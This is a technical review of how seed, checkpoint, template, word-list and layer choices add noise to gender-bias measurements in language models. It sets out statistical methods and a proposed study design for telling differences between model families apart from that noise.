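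The random seed fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training text. Two runs that differ only in seed therefore show how far apart models can end up by chance.

In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained BERT 25 times with different seeds. They then trained five small classifiers on top of each model to decide which person a pronoun refers to, and tested them on Winogender, a set of template sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation between each occupation's gender lean in a classifier's answers and its actual gender make-up in US labour statistics. Averaged over each model's five classifiers, the correlation had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11 across seeds. If the seed had made no difference, the standard deviation would have been about 0.05.

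The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, while accuracy hardly varied (62.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points), so runs with similar accuracy could differ greatly in bias. With 25 classifiers per seed, the correlation was still 0.57 for seed 1 and 0.37 for seed 0.

*Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (Tang and Jiang, 2022) compared scores for individual professions, which is closer to comparing association profiles. Models from five BERT runs filled the blank in sentences such as "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions. Each profession's score is the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", averaged over checkpoints from late in training. Scores from two runs correlated at only about 0.60.

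With 923 professions, the standard error of the correlation is only about 0.02, so a shortage of professions can't explain this. The choice of score may explain some of it. The score is a ratio with no upper limit, so a few extreme professions can dominate an ordinary correlation. Each score also comes from a single sentence. A rank correlation over several sentences might be higher. Even so, a correlation of 0.60 between Llama and Qwen on this measure would not be evidence that the families differ.

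More recently, Yahia and colleagues tested ten runs of Pythia 410M on two benchmarks of stereotyped sentences. The table gives the variation across seeds, with standard deviations in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation, all bias types | Standard deviation, gender | Gender score, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 1.21 | 1.31 | 56.9% to 61.3% |
| StereoSet | 0.84 | 1.36 | 62.8% to 67.5% |

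Scores for some other bias types varied far more. Those for physical appearance, which has only 72 sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs, had a standard deviation of 5.9 points and a range of 19. For gender, changing the seed produced about half as much variation on CrowS-Pairs as switching among the 25 data recipes did in larger models, and over four fifths as much on StereoSet.

The total score can stay fairly steady across runs even when the results for many individual pairs change. On the 320 gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs, a standard deviation of 1.31 points is about four pairs. The total would vary by that much if 250 pairs came out the same way in every run and the other 70 were decided by coin tosses.

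Two of the ten runs also went wrong in training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who trained the new seeds, report sudden jumps in prediction error for seeds 3 and 4 only. These two seeds have the lowest overall CrowS-Pairs scores in Yahia and colleagues' results. Leaving them out reduces the standard deviation of the overall score from 1.21 to 0.73 on CrowS-Pairs and from 0.84 to 0.58 on StereoSet. The ten-seed figures may therefore overstate the noise among successful runs, the kind developers release.

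van der Wal and colleagues also measured gender bias in the output of these models. They attribute its large variance to unreliable benchmarks rather than to real differences in bias. Yahia and colleagues' overall scores are consistent with this. If some runs were really more biased than others, the two benchmarks should tend to identify the same ones. Across the eight successful runs, however, the two sets of scores correlate at −0.57, which with so few runs is indistinguishable from zero.

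Seed noise may be smaller in 8B models than in smaller ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones did not. Predictions also converged more reliably for frequent words and function words than for rare words and content words. Predictions of "he" and "she" may therefore vary less between seeds than predictions of occupation names.

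All these measurements come from model output, and the seed studies that examine activations don't measure gender. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven linguistic properties, including part of speech, sentiment and which expressions refer to the same thing, and found similar results across seeds. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained one model with three seeds, compared the layers within each run, and found nearly the same pattern of similarity between layers in all three. Both findings could hold even if the gender ranking of occupations differed between seeds. No one appears to have published a measurement of latent gender scores across training seeds, although the ten Pythia 410M runs are public and would give 45 pairs of profiles.

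### The checkpoint

Scores also change during a single training run. In Yahia and colleagues' results for Pythia 1B, the CrowS-Pairs gender score fell from 62.8% at step 46,000 to 55.9% at step 53,000, which is only 5% of the training. The standard deviation across the eleven checkpoints they tested from the second half of the run was 1.8 points, more than the 1.3 points between the final checkpoints of the ten smaller models.

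The last four checkpoints were within a point of each other, probably because the training schedule changes the weights less and less toward the end. Final checkpoints are therefore safer to compare than intermediate ones. The benchmark also has low sensitivity. Pythia 1B's score rose by only 0.6 points over the whole of training, less than the usual variation between checkpoints.

Results for individual professions fluctuate more than the average across professions. Tang and Jiang followed RoBERTa through the second half of its training, long after its prediction error had levelled off. The standard deviation of the he/she ratio across checkpoints ranged from 21% of the mean for the steadiest profession to 95% for the least steady. Rare professions fluctuated about as much as common ones. A longer list of professions makes the average steadier, but not the result for any one profession.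 To steady that, researchers would have to average over several late checkpoints, and many developers release only the last one.

*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) tracks gender in the activations of a Dutch BERT model and fits a new gender direction at each checkpoint. A word's score can therefore change because its activation moved or because the direction did, so a change in score is weak evidence that the association itself changed.

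### Numerical precision

Researchers usually run models with 16-bit numbers to save memory. Yahia and colleagues used bfloat16 for all the models in their causal tracing except Pythia, which they ran in float16. Rounding changes a number by up to 0.4% in bfloat16 and up to 0.05% in float16.

Rounding errors go in both directions and mostly cancel when a dot product adds up thousands of terms. As a rough estimate from the format alone, rounding an activation to bfloat16 once changes its gender score by about 0.2% of a typical score along a random direction. A model with 32 layers adds to the activation 64 times, so if it rounds after each addition and the errors are independent, the total error is between 1% and 2%. That could swap two occupations with nearly equal scores, but it couldn't move "nurse" to the other end of the list.

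Rounding causes larger errors when activations are unusually large. Near 1,000, bfloat16 can represent only every fourth whole number, and a gender direction that gives weight to an activation of that size picks up the error. Researchers can detect this by running some of the prompts in 32-bit arithmetic, but not by rerunning them on the same system, because the rounding tends to repeat exactly.

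### The word list

Researchers test only some of the occupations they could have chosen, and a different list would give a somewhat different result. Longer lists reduce this error. If the true correlation between two profiles is 0.60, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.18 with the 14 professions that Bouchouchi and colleagues used, 0.09 with 50 and 0.02 with 923. Allowing for this error can change whether a finding is significant. When Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing bias in BERT, the p-value for the difference was 0.005 when they allowed only for variation between seeds, and 0.132 when they also allowed for the choice of occupations.

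A longer word list doesn't remove an error that the words share. For example, researchers might keep only occupation names that Llama's tokenizer leaves whole. Another family's tokenizer might split "electrician", "technician" and "beautician" into pieces with the same ending. If the researchers take the activation at the last piece, the second model's first layer receives the same vector there for all three words, which may pull their scores together. That would lower profile agreement even if both models associate the occupations with gender in the same way. Adding more names chosen by the same rule would only make the false difference look more certain.

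Researchers can detect this fault by calculating agreement separately for names that both tokenizers leave whole and names that one of them splits. *Is She Even Relevant?* makes the score less dependent on the ending by averaging the activations of all the word's pieces. In BERT, the activation at every piece can reflect the whole word, but in a left-to-right model such as Llama, the activation at the first piece can't reflect the pieces that follow. The average still gives that first activation equal weight.

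### The sentence template

Small changes in wording can have large effects on output. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open-weight models prompts about a person with a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair. They varied whether the prompt referred to gender and whether it contained an instruction, then compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". The distance between two versions of a prompt is

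D = ½ Σ |P₁(g) − P₂(g)|

where the sum covers the three pronouns. If their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in one version and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in the other, D is 0.5.

Most of the models had an average distance of about 0.5 overall and about 0.6 for references to gender alone. The overall figure means that, on average, about half of the probability moved to other pronouns, which can happen without changing the most likely one. Gao and Kreiss describe it more loosely as a change of pronoun in roughly half of the test cases.

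Prompts that looked more like a test of gender bias systematically made "he" less likely and "they" more likely. Relative to the change for "he", the change was 0.11 higher for "she" and 0.25 higher for "they". Averaging over more prompts of the same kind would not remove this shift. It might not matter for comparing families if every model shifted equally, but Llama-3.1-8B shifted much less than the other five, so its apparent bias relative to Qwen could depend on the prompt. Llama's smaller shift may not be due to its family. The paper describes all six models as instruction-tuned, but "Llama-3.1-8B" is Meta's name for the base model.

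The prompts' design may account for some of the measured shift. As printed, the multiple-choice prompt offers "he" and "she" when it asks for the next word, but "he" and "they" when it asks for a pronoun. That difference alone would favour "they" in the pronoun version. For their analysis of generated answers, Gao and Kreiss excluded conditions in which more than 60% of a model's answers contained no pronoun. This removed two to five of the eleven conditions, depending on the model, so the averages for two models can cover different prompts.

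They also repeated an existing test on Flan-T5, a family of Google models, after adding "Gender Bias Test:" to the start of each prompt. The table gives the bias scores for one of the test's question sets.

| Flan-T5 version | Original prompt | With the added words |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Large | 0.42 | −0.10 |
| XL | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| XXL | 0.80 | 0.19 |

A three-word change removed most of the measured bias and reversed its sign in one model. The ranking of the models changed much less. Only Base and Large swapped places, and their original scores were almost equal. Comparisons between models can therefore be more robust than the scores themselves, at least within one family.

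A template can also shift a model's baseline. Tang and Jiang tried to correct for each model's default preference for "he" by dividing every score by the he/she ratio from a sentence with no profession in it. That ratio varied so much that the correction made the seeds look more different. A longer list of professions doesn't reduce this error, because the same ratio applies to all of them. Estimating the default from several neutral sentences would reduce it.

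When measuring activations, Bouchouchi and colleagues average each item over six phrases. If the phrases have independent errors of equal size, this reduces the error in the item's score by a factor of about 2.4. Averaging won't remove an effect that all six phrases share.

### The token and the layer

Researchers choose the token and the layer once for the whole study, so any effect of the choice applies to every item. The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which studied behaviours and personality traits rather than gender. It estimated directions for 36 of them in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using seven types of prompt for each. The activation came from the answer, such as "Yes", in prompt types that ended with one, and from the last token of the question in those that stopped before the answer.

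Directions for the same behaviour had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which two types of prompt they came from. If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between items' scores along two directions would equal the cosine between them. In general it is

r = v₁ᵀΣv₂ / √(v₁ᵀΣv₁ · v₂ᵀΣv₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the items' activations. Real activations vary unequally, so the correlation can be higher or lower than the cosine. A cosine of 0.07 is still a warning that two studies of one model might produce almost unrelated rankings.

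The sign of a score can change with the layer, as it did for some of the female-leaning occupations in Marin-Llobet and colleagues' images. The gender direction may be more stable across layers. *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* (2020) estimated a separate direction at each layer and found that later ones were similar to the first. Reporting scores at several relative depths shows how much a conclusion depends on the layer, which a longer word list can't do.

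### The sample used to fit the direction

A direction estimated from a limited set of examples contains some error, and that error affects the scores of all occupations together. The only way to reduce it is to fit the direction on more or better examples. Scoring 500 occupations instead of 50 leaves it unchanged.

The steering-vector study measured this error by drawing random subsets from 500 pairs of prompts. For most of the 36 behaviours, a direction from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the direction from all 500, and 150 pairs raised this to more than 0.95. These figures are somewhat flattering, because the 500 pairs included the subset. If pairs vary randomly around a true difference, the expected cosine between the true direction and an estimate from n pairs is about

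1 / √(1 + τ²/n)

where τ² is the variance of the pairs divided by the squared length of the true difference. A cosine of exactly 0.9 at 100 pairs implies that τ² is about 31. The cosine with the true direction is then 0.87, and two separate sets of 100 pairs would give directions with a cosine of only 0.76.

Measuring gender should take fewer pairs when the two sides differ only in a word such as "she" or "he", because the pairs then contain less unrelated variation. But adding sentences can't fully replace adding word pairs. An and colleagues used thousands of contexts for each gendered word, which averages out differences between sentences but not the peculiarities of their nine word pairs.

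An estimated direction can be stable and still be wrong. In the steering-vector study, when the prompts contained an instruction and stopped before the answer, ten pairs were enough to estimate a direction that had a cosine above 0.95 with the full estimate in most datasets. Yet directions from different prompts of this kind had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with each other. More pairs would make each direction more precise but would not make the directions more similar.

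For methods that learn many directions at once, the random seed used in fitting is another source of noise. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions, with a new seed. In a dictionary of 512 directions, 91.8% had a match in the retrained version, but in one of 32,768 only 54.5% did. A gender feature that appears in one model's large dictionary but not another's may therefore reflect the seed rather than a difference between the models.

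Even a well-estimated direction can fail on individual items. In tests on 36 behaviours, adding the corresponding direction to Llama 2's activations moved its answers the intended way on average, but about a third of the test samples moved the opposite way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and it was lower where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. Researchers can check for this similarity before using a gender direction by calculating the cosine between each word pair's activation difference and the average difference across pairs.

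## How to separate family differences from noise

A gap in gender scores between Llama and Qwen means little until researchers know how large a gap chance alone produces. They usually write each score as a sum of parts, estimate how much each part varies, and compare the variation due to family with the rest.

### The parts of a score

Suppose researchers score item i with template t in training run r of family f, after allowing for the length of each model's vectors. The latent gender score is

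s = μ + Iᵢ + F_f + R_r + (IF)_if + T_t + ε

The grand mean μ is the average of all the scores. The item effect Iᵢ is how far an item's average across all families, such as the average for "nurse", lies from μ. The family effect F_f is how far a family's average, such as Llama's, lies from μ. R_r is the effect of the particular model or run within its family. The item-by-family interaction (IF)_if is how far the average for "nurse" in Llama lies from what the item and family effects predict. The template effect T_t shifts every item's score by the same amount. The residual ε contains everything else, including any effect specific to one item in one run or one template.

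These terms bear on the six meanings of "consistent" in different ways.

| Claim | Where to look | What a family difference looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A gender signal exists | Spread of Iᵢ + (IF)_if within each family | In one family, items spread no further than along random directions |
| Items lean the same way | Sign of μ + Iᵢ + F_f + (IF)_if | The sign changes between families; a large F_f, meaning a different default lean, can change it for many items at once |
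| Items fall in the same order | (IF)_if, after standardising each model's scores | A large interaction |
| The signal follows the same course over the layers | All terms, fitted again at each relative depth | The spread of items peaks at a different depth |
| The signal has the same strength | Spread of Iᵢ + (IF)_if within each family | Items spread much further in one family |
| The signal has the same causal effect | A separate fit, with the change in output after ablation as the score | A large F_f |

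If scores are not standardised, a large interaction can appear even when two models rank the items in the same order. In the invented example of Models A and B, whose average scores were 0 and −1.5, the grand mean is −0.75, the family effects are +0.75 and −0.75, and the item effect for "nurse" is +2.5. Adding these gives a predicted score for "nurse" of +2.5 in Model A and +1.0 in Model B. The actual scores are +4.0 and −0.5, so the interaction is +1.5 in Model A and −1.5 in Model B. Both models rank the occupations identically, and the interaction arises only because Model A spreads them further apart. Centring each model's scores and dividing them by that model's standard deviation removes the interaction.

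On this standardised scale, the profile agreement between two models equals the share of variance due to the item effect. If agreement is 0.60, the two models share 60% of the variance, and the other 40% combines family differences, differences between runs, and measurement error.

### Fitting the terms together

A mixed-effects model estimates all the terms at once. It estimates a separate value for each level of a fixed effect, and those values apply only to those levels. It treats the levels of a random effect as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. Occupations are usually random effects, because researchers want to know about occupations in general rather than just the 50 on their list.

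Items and templates are *crossed* with families, since every model receives every item in every template. Runs are *nested* within families, since each run belongs to one family. This nesting causes the main difficulty, because with only one run per family, the family effect F_f and the run effect R_r always occur together and no software can separate them. Nor can it separate how an item behaves differently in that family from how it behaves differently in that run.

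*An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) uses a mixed-effects model to test whether a user's dialect changes the restaurants and products that language models recommend. Dialect and model size are fixed effects, while question and seed are random effects. The seed varies a trained model's answers but not its training, so it covers only part of ε. The paper fits each model family separately, which can show an effect in one family and none in another but doesn't test whether the families differ. Testing that requires a single mixed-effects model that includes both families and an interaction term.

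Kazemi and colleagues report several of these terms for model output. On their scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), the standard deviation was 0.11 between the averages of the eight models and 0.67 between the averages of the 22 roles. The averages for each role in each model had a standard deviation of 0.68, barely more than for roles alone. Any interaction between model and role was therefore small, so the models seem to have largely agreed on which roles lean female. But at least four of the eight are Llama models or derived from one, so the variation between models may understate the variation between families.

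### Correcting agreement for measurement error

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that comes from one source. When the source is items and researchers average k measurements of each, it is a measure of reliability:

ICC(1,k) = σ²_item / (σ²_item + σ²_error / k)

Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, use the ICC to estimate how well 16 language models could match human opinion. They had 304 people rate how strongly 316 physical attributes, such as a defined jawline, go with women, men and non-binary people. Each attribute got about 17 ratings per gender. The square root of the ICC approximates the noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation any model could reach with the average ratings, even if it predicted the true average for every attribute. People agreed most about women and least about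 non-binary people, so a correlation that is poor for ratings of women can be good for ratings of non-binary people.

For latent gender scores, templates take the place of raters. If the error variance in a single template is 1.5 times the variance between items, one template has a reliability of 0.40, and the average of six has a reliability of 0.80.

When both sides of a comparison contain error, the ceiling is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Dividing the observed agreement by the ceiling gives the agreement corrected for measurement error:

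r_corrected = r_observed / √(ρ_A · ρ_B)

Suppose two models have a profile agreement of 0.60 and reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.80. The ceiling on agreement is √(0.75 × 0.80), or about 0.77, and corrected agreement is 0.60/0.77, which is also about 0.77. The two results match only because 0.75 × 0.80 equals the observed agreement of 0.60. Measurement error accounts for an average of 22.5% of the variance in the two profiles. Subtracting this from the 40% that the models don't share leaves 17.5% that is stable within each model but differs between them.

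That 17.5% isn't evidence that the families differ, because it could come from differences between training runs. To account for these, researchers can replace each family's reliability with the agreement between two runs of that family. If that agreement is 0.60 in both families, roughly the figure for Tang and Jiang's BERT runs, corrected agreement is 0.60/√(0.60 × 0.60), or 1.0, and the families differ no more than two runs of one model do. The BERT figure is only a stand-in because it comes from pronoun probabilities, and researchers need the agreement between latent gender scores from two runs of an 8B model.

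The correction also assumes that the errors in the two profiles are independent. They won't be if both models were tested on the same templates and some template pushes "nurse" toward the female end in every model. Such a shared error raises the observed agreement, and the correction then raises it further, sometimes above 1. Researchers can avoid this by scoring Model A on half of the templates and Model B on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. The correction must then use the reliabilities of the half-sets. Reporting the observed and corrected values together is safest.

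### One run from each family

The same problem affects differences in a single score, such as a benchmark result. In Yahia and colleagues' ten runs of Pythia 410M, the overall CrowS-Pairs score had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. If two families vary this much from run to run and researchers have one run of each, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.21² + 1.21²) = 1.71

A gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.4 points, to be significant at the 5% level.

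This threshold is uncertain. The standard deviation comes from only ten runs, and allowing for that raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.26 and the threshold to 3.9 points. Using only the gender pairs, which have a standard deviation of 1.31, gives a threshold of 3.6 points at the original multiplier. Leaving out the two runs that went wrong in training lowers the standard deviation to 0.73 and the threshold to 2.0. There is a good case for leaving them out, because van der Wal and colleagues identified them as outliers without looking at bias.

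A larger problem is that all these figures come from one small model, Pythia 410M. Applying them to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B assumes that new runs of those models would vary as much as new runs of Pythia 410M, and outsiders cannot check this because they have no other runs of either model. Even so, a rough allowance for run-to-run variation is better than the usual practice of leaving it out, which assumes it is zero.

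### Resampling items and runs

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. Researchers resample the original list of items with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the result, repeat this thousands of times, and use the range of the middle 95% of results as a confidence interval.

Yahia and colleagues used 10,000 such resamples for their four base models. The interval for the average preference for gender stereotypes was 0.213 to 0.286 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.146 to 0.216 in Pythia 1B. Even if we treat the two intervals as independent, the averages differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so another set of similar sentences would probably also show a stronger preference in this Qwen model than in this Pythia model.

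It doesn't follow that the Qwen and Pythia families differ, because every resample contains the same two trained models. With n items and r runs per family, the variance of the difference between two family averages that is due to chance is

2σ²_R / r + 2σ²_IF / n + 2σ²_ε / (nr)

where ε is independent for each item and run. The template effect cancels out if both families receive the same templates. Adding items shrinks the last two terms but leaves 2σ²_R / r unchanged. With one run per family, a million sentences would establish very precisely that these two models differ, and the difference could still be entirely due to their seeds.

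Sellam and colleagues found a significant difference in gender bias (p = 0.009) between two BERT runs with the same architecture, data and recipe. If the runs had come from different developers, the result would have looked like a difference between families.

Their solution, the Multi-Bootstrap, resamples runs as well as items. For a comparison of two families, each repetition has three steps:

- Draw runs with replacement from each family separately, since a Llama run has no natural partner among the Qwen runs.
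- Draw one list of items with replacement and use it for both families.
- Compute the score for each drawn run, average within each family, and take the difference.

The one-sided p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference between the families has the opposite sign from the observed difference. Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions to compare two ways to reduce gender bias. Resampling only the occupations gave a p-value of 0.053, while resampling both occupations and runs gave 0.132. Leaving out the variation between runs therefore overstates the evidence, as does leaving out the choice of occupations.

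The bootstrap can't make up for missing runs. If a family has one run, every draw returns that run, so the estimated variation between runs is zero. With two runs, the estimated variance of the family's mean is on average only half the true value. When only one version of a model exists, Sellam and colleagues recommend treating it as fixed and reporting where its score falls in the distribution for the other model. They advise interpreting such results conservatively because the single model's variance is unknown. Researchers could check whether Llama 3.2 1B scores outside the range of the ten Pythia runs, but not whether another Llama run would too.

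### Shuffling the family labels

A permutation test shuffles labels and checks how often the shuffled data give a result at least as large as the real one. Shuffling the item labels in one model, as in the calibration of similarity scores, tests whether two profiles agree more than chance would predict. To test whether families differ, researchers have to shuffle the family labels instead. They compute how much higher profile agreement is within families than between them, then recompute that difference for every possible assignment of whole runs to families.

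The number of runs per family limits how small this test's p-value can be. Six runs can form two groups of three in only 10 ways, so with three runs per family the p-value can't fall below 0.10. With four runs per family there are 35 ways, and the minimum is 0.029. With one run per family there is only one grouping, so the test can't detect a difference. Shuffling the labels of individual scores would produce many more combinations, but it would treat 50 occupations in one run as 50 independent pieces of evidence about the family.

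The same reasoning applies to other groupings of models. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) measured stereotypes in six models and four languages. Every open-weight model scored higher than every API-only model in every matching category and language. For race, the gap between the two groups ranged from 0.130 in English to 0.170 in Spanish. This separation could still be due to chance. If the labels "open" and "API" were assigned to six models at random, the open models would all score higher than the API models at least one time in 20, however many there were of each kind. Repeating the result in four languages adds little evidence, because the same six models were tested in each. The paper rightly reports the gap as an observed pattern, not as an effect of access type.

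### Showing that two families agree

To support a claim of consistency, researchers need an equivalence test. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a small or noisy study will rarely find a significant one. For an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin in advance, which is the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. In the common version, two one-sided tests at the 5% level, families count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

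With one run per family and a standard error of 1.71 points, the 90% interval extends 2.8 points on either side of the observed gap. If that gap is 1 point, the interval runs from −1.8 to +3.8. The result is then inconclusive, because the gap isn't significant but the families don't count as equivalent within a margin of 3 points either. Even two identical scores couldn't establish equivalence within 2 points.

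Yahia and colleagues' results on instruction training show how much depends on the margin. They take confidence intervals that include zero as part of their evidence that this training largely preserves the causal role of particular activations. For gender, restoring the subject's activation after the first layer had almost the same effect in the base and instruct models:

| Model | Change in the share of the preference restored | 95% interval |
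|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.07 |

All three models pass with a margin of 0.10, but only Qwen clearly passes with a margin of 0.05. The evidence is weaker for the whole network. The largest difference at any layer and position in Llama was 0.07, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.20. The maximum of many noisy differences tends to overestimate the true maximum, so the true value may well be smaller, but these data alone can't show that the differences are within 0.10 everywhere.

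For profile agreement, the margin is a minimum level of agreement. If two models agree at 0.85 over 50 occupations, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 0.77, so researchers can claim that agreement exceeds 0.75 but not that it exceeds 0.80. A reasonable minimum would be slightly below the agreement between two runs of the same family, since it makes no sense to require 0.90 between families if two runs of one model agree at only 0.60.

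### Testing many layers and items

Four model families form six pairs, so comparing every pair on 50 occupations at ten relative depths takes 3,000 tests. If the families didn't differ, about 150 of these would still be significant at the 5% level. A paper that reported only the most striking ones could describe a detailed pattern of differences that didn't exist.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/m, and counts that one and all those before it as significant. Suppose five occupations have p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.040 and 0.300. Under Bonferroni,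 only the first is significant, because the threshold is 0.01. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the first four are significant, because the fourth equals its limit of 4 × 0.01.

A Bonferroni correction across layers is stricter than necessary because neighbouring layers have similar activations. A permutation test can account for this similarity. Researchers repeatedly shuffle the family labels across runs, record the largest family difference at any layer in each shuffle, and compare the largest observed difference with those values. This works only if there are enough runs to shuffle.

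It also helps to decide beforehand which comparison matters most. Kazemi and colleagues specified one primary estimate (the shift between survey answers and stories) and one secondary test in advance. They treated the other breakdowns as descriptive, and reported p-values with and without Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They also clustered standard errors by role, so that thousands of answers about the same 22 roles didn't count as thousands of independent observations. A study of model families could likewise choose profile agreement at one relative depth as its primary estimate and report the other layers as background.

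Correcting for multiple comparisons matters less when a pattern is widespread. In Wan and colleagues' human ratings, 53% of the 316 attributes were significantly more associated with one gender than with the others. About 5%, or 16 attributes, would reach significance by chance, so the general finding holds even if some individual results are false positives.

### Variation within and between families

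The intraclass correlation can also measure how much a model's default lean depends on its family:

ICC_family = σ²_F / (σ²_F + σ²_R)

A value near 1 means that models within a family have similar leans and that families differ. A value near 0 means that two models from the same family are no more alike than two from different families. When the models within a family differ in size or version, σ²_R includes variance from those differences as well as from the seed.

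Bolzoni and Capraro tested ten chat models, including two Claude models and two from the GPT-5 family, so their results allow a rough estimate of the family effect. The models' average answers give an ICC of about 0.67, which would mean that family accounts for two thirds of the variance. But the variation within families comes from only those two pairs, and a standard test gives p = 0.24, so the data are compatible with either a strong family effect or none.

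*Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) had nine models predict gender and also found that the two variants in each family generally gave similar results, except for the Mistral models. Versions adapted to medical text showed the same tendencies as the originals, with slightly more bias. This suggests that σ²_R is often small. However, related models can share training data or even weights, so they are likely to be more alike than independent runs of one recipe.

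*Gender Representation in Large Language Models* (Urman, Domahidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question most directly. Urman and colleagues tested 24 open-weight models in six languages (English, German, Russian, Czech, Albanian and Serbian) and accounted for variation both between and within families. They measured the models' associations of women, men and non-binary people with five stereotype dimensions: agency, communality, dominance, weakness and giftedness. Traditional stereotypes persisted with varying strength, and associations with non-binary people differed substantially between languages. They conclude that both context and technical factors affect which biases a study finds.

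They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and concluded that the associations are embedded in the models' parameters and don't result from sampling. This makes sampling noise in ε an unlikely explanation. The finding doesn't separate F_f from R_r, because the chance effects of a training run are embedded in the parameters too. The results are also limited to the models' output. An ICC for latent gender scores in the same 24 models would show whether families differ more in what they encode or in what they express.

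### Can four families support a family effect?

Many comparisons include only four or five families, which is too few to estimate reliably how much families vary. With four families, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between them runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate, so if the estimate is 2 points, the true value could be anywhere from 1.1 to 7.5. This calculation assumes that the families are independent, and shared training data makes the estimate even less reliable.

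One reply is partial pooling. Instead of taking each family's average at face value, the model moves it toward the grand mean, and moves it further when the data are noisier. With r runs in a family, the estimated family effect is the observed deviation multiplied by

λ = σ²_F / (σ²_F + σ²_R / r)

Suppose Llama's one run scores 3 points above the grand mean, and the standard deviation is 2 points across families and 1.21 points across runs. Then λ is 0.73, and the estimated family effect is 0.73 × 3 = 2.2 points. Shrinking the estimate this way guards against reading too much into one extreme run, and the same method can be used for the 50 item-by-family effects of a list of occupations.

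Partial pooling only reduces the problem, because λ depends on σ_F, the true standard deviation between families, which four families can't determine. If σ_F is 1.1 points, the estimate falls to 1.4, and if it is 7.5, the estimate rises to 2.9. Researchers can supply a plausible range for σ_F from earlier studies, as Bayesian methods do, but they should report how much the estimate changes over that range. If each family has only one run, they also have to get σ_R from elsewhere.

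The other reply is to make a narrower claim. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) treats model family as a fixed effect, alongside the occupation, language, gender and personality in the prompt. Each family gets its own coefficient, which describes the tested models, so the analysis doesn't need to estimate how much families vary in general. Such claims are useful because people use particular released models, not training recipes. Resampling items and templates is enough to support a claim that Qwen3 8B ranks occupations differently from Llama 3.1 8B. A claim about Qwen and Llama models in general also requires several models or runs from each family, and one about model families in general requires many more families.

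## A study design that could answer the question

None of the studies described so far has measured profile agreement between text models from several families, although the models, word lists and methods are public. A suitable study would compare twelve base models from six families. It would also compare repeated training runs of a single model to show how much agreement to expect.

### The claim and the smallest difference that matters

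The main claim to test should be that base models of similar size from different families rank occupations in the same order along their gender directions. Order is the best place to start because it doesn't depend on vector length or on where zero lies. Secondary questions can include which gender each occupation leans toward, how strong the association is, how it changes across layers, and what causal effect it has.

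Two training runs that differ only in seed don't agree perfectly, so a reasonable rule is to count families as consistent if their agreement is at most 0.10 below the agreement between such runs. If two profiles have bell-shaped scores and correlate at r, the fraction of occupation pairs they put in opposite orders is arccos(r)/π. When r falls from 0.75 to 0.65, that fraction rises from 23% to 27%, an increase of fewer than one pair in 20.

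### The panel

Each family contributes two models, and each model has a base and an instruct version.

| Family | Newer model | Older model | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | The older model has a much smaller vocabulary |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 models wrote some of Qwen3's training text |
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 7B | The newer model learned from a larger one |
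| Mistral (Mistral AI) | Ministral 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Mistral AI cut the newer model down from 24B |
| Olmo (Ai2) | Olmo 3 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Both use the same tokenizer |
| Granite (IBM) | Granite 3.1 8B | Granite 7B | The older model copies the design of Llama 2 |

With only one model per family, researchers couldn't tell whether a result reflected the family or just that model. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) shows this risk in model output. Across professions, 57% of Gemma 2 9B's associations were male, compared with 54.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 63.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. The gap between the two Llama models is more than three times the gap between the two similar-sized models. The table pairs models from different generations of each family, which keeps size roughly constant. Researchers should still compare the weights within each pair and replace any model whose training started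 from its partner's weights.

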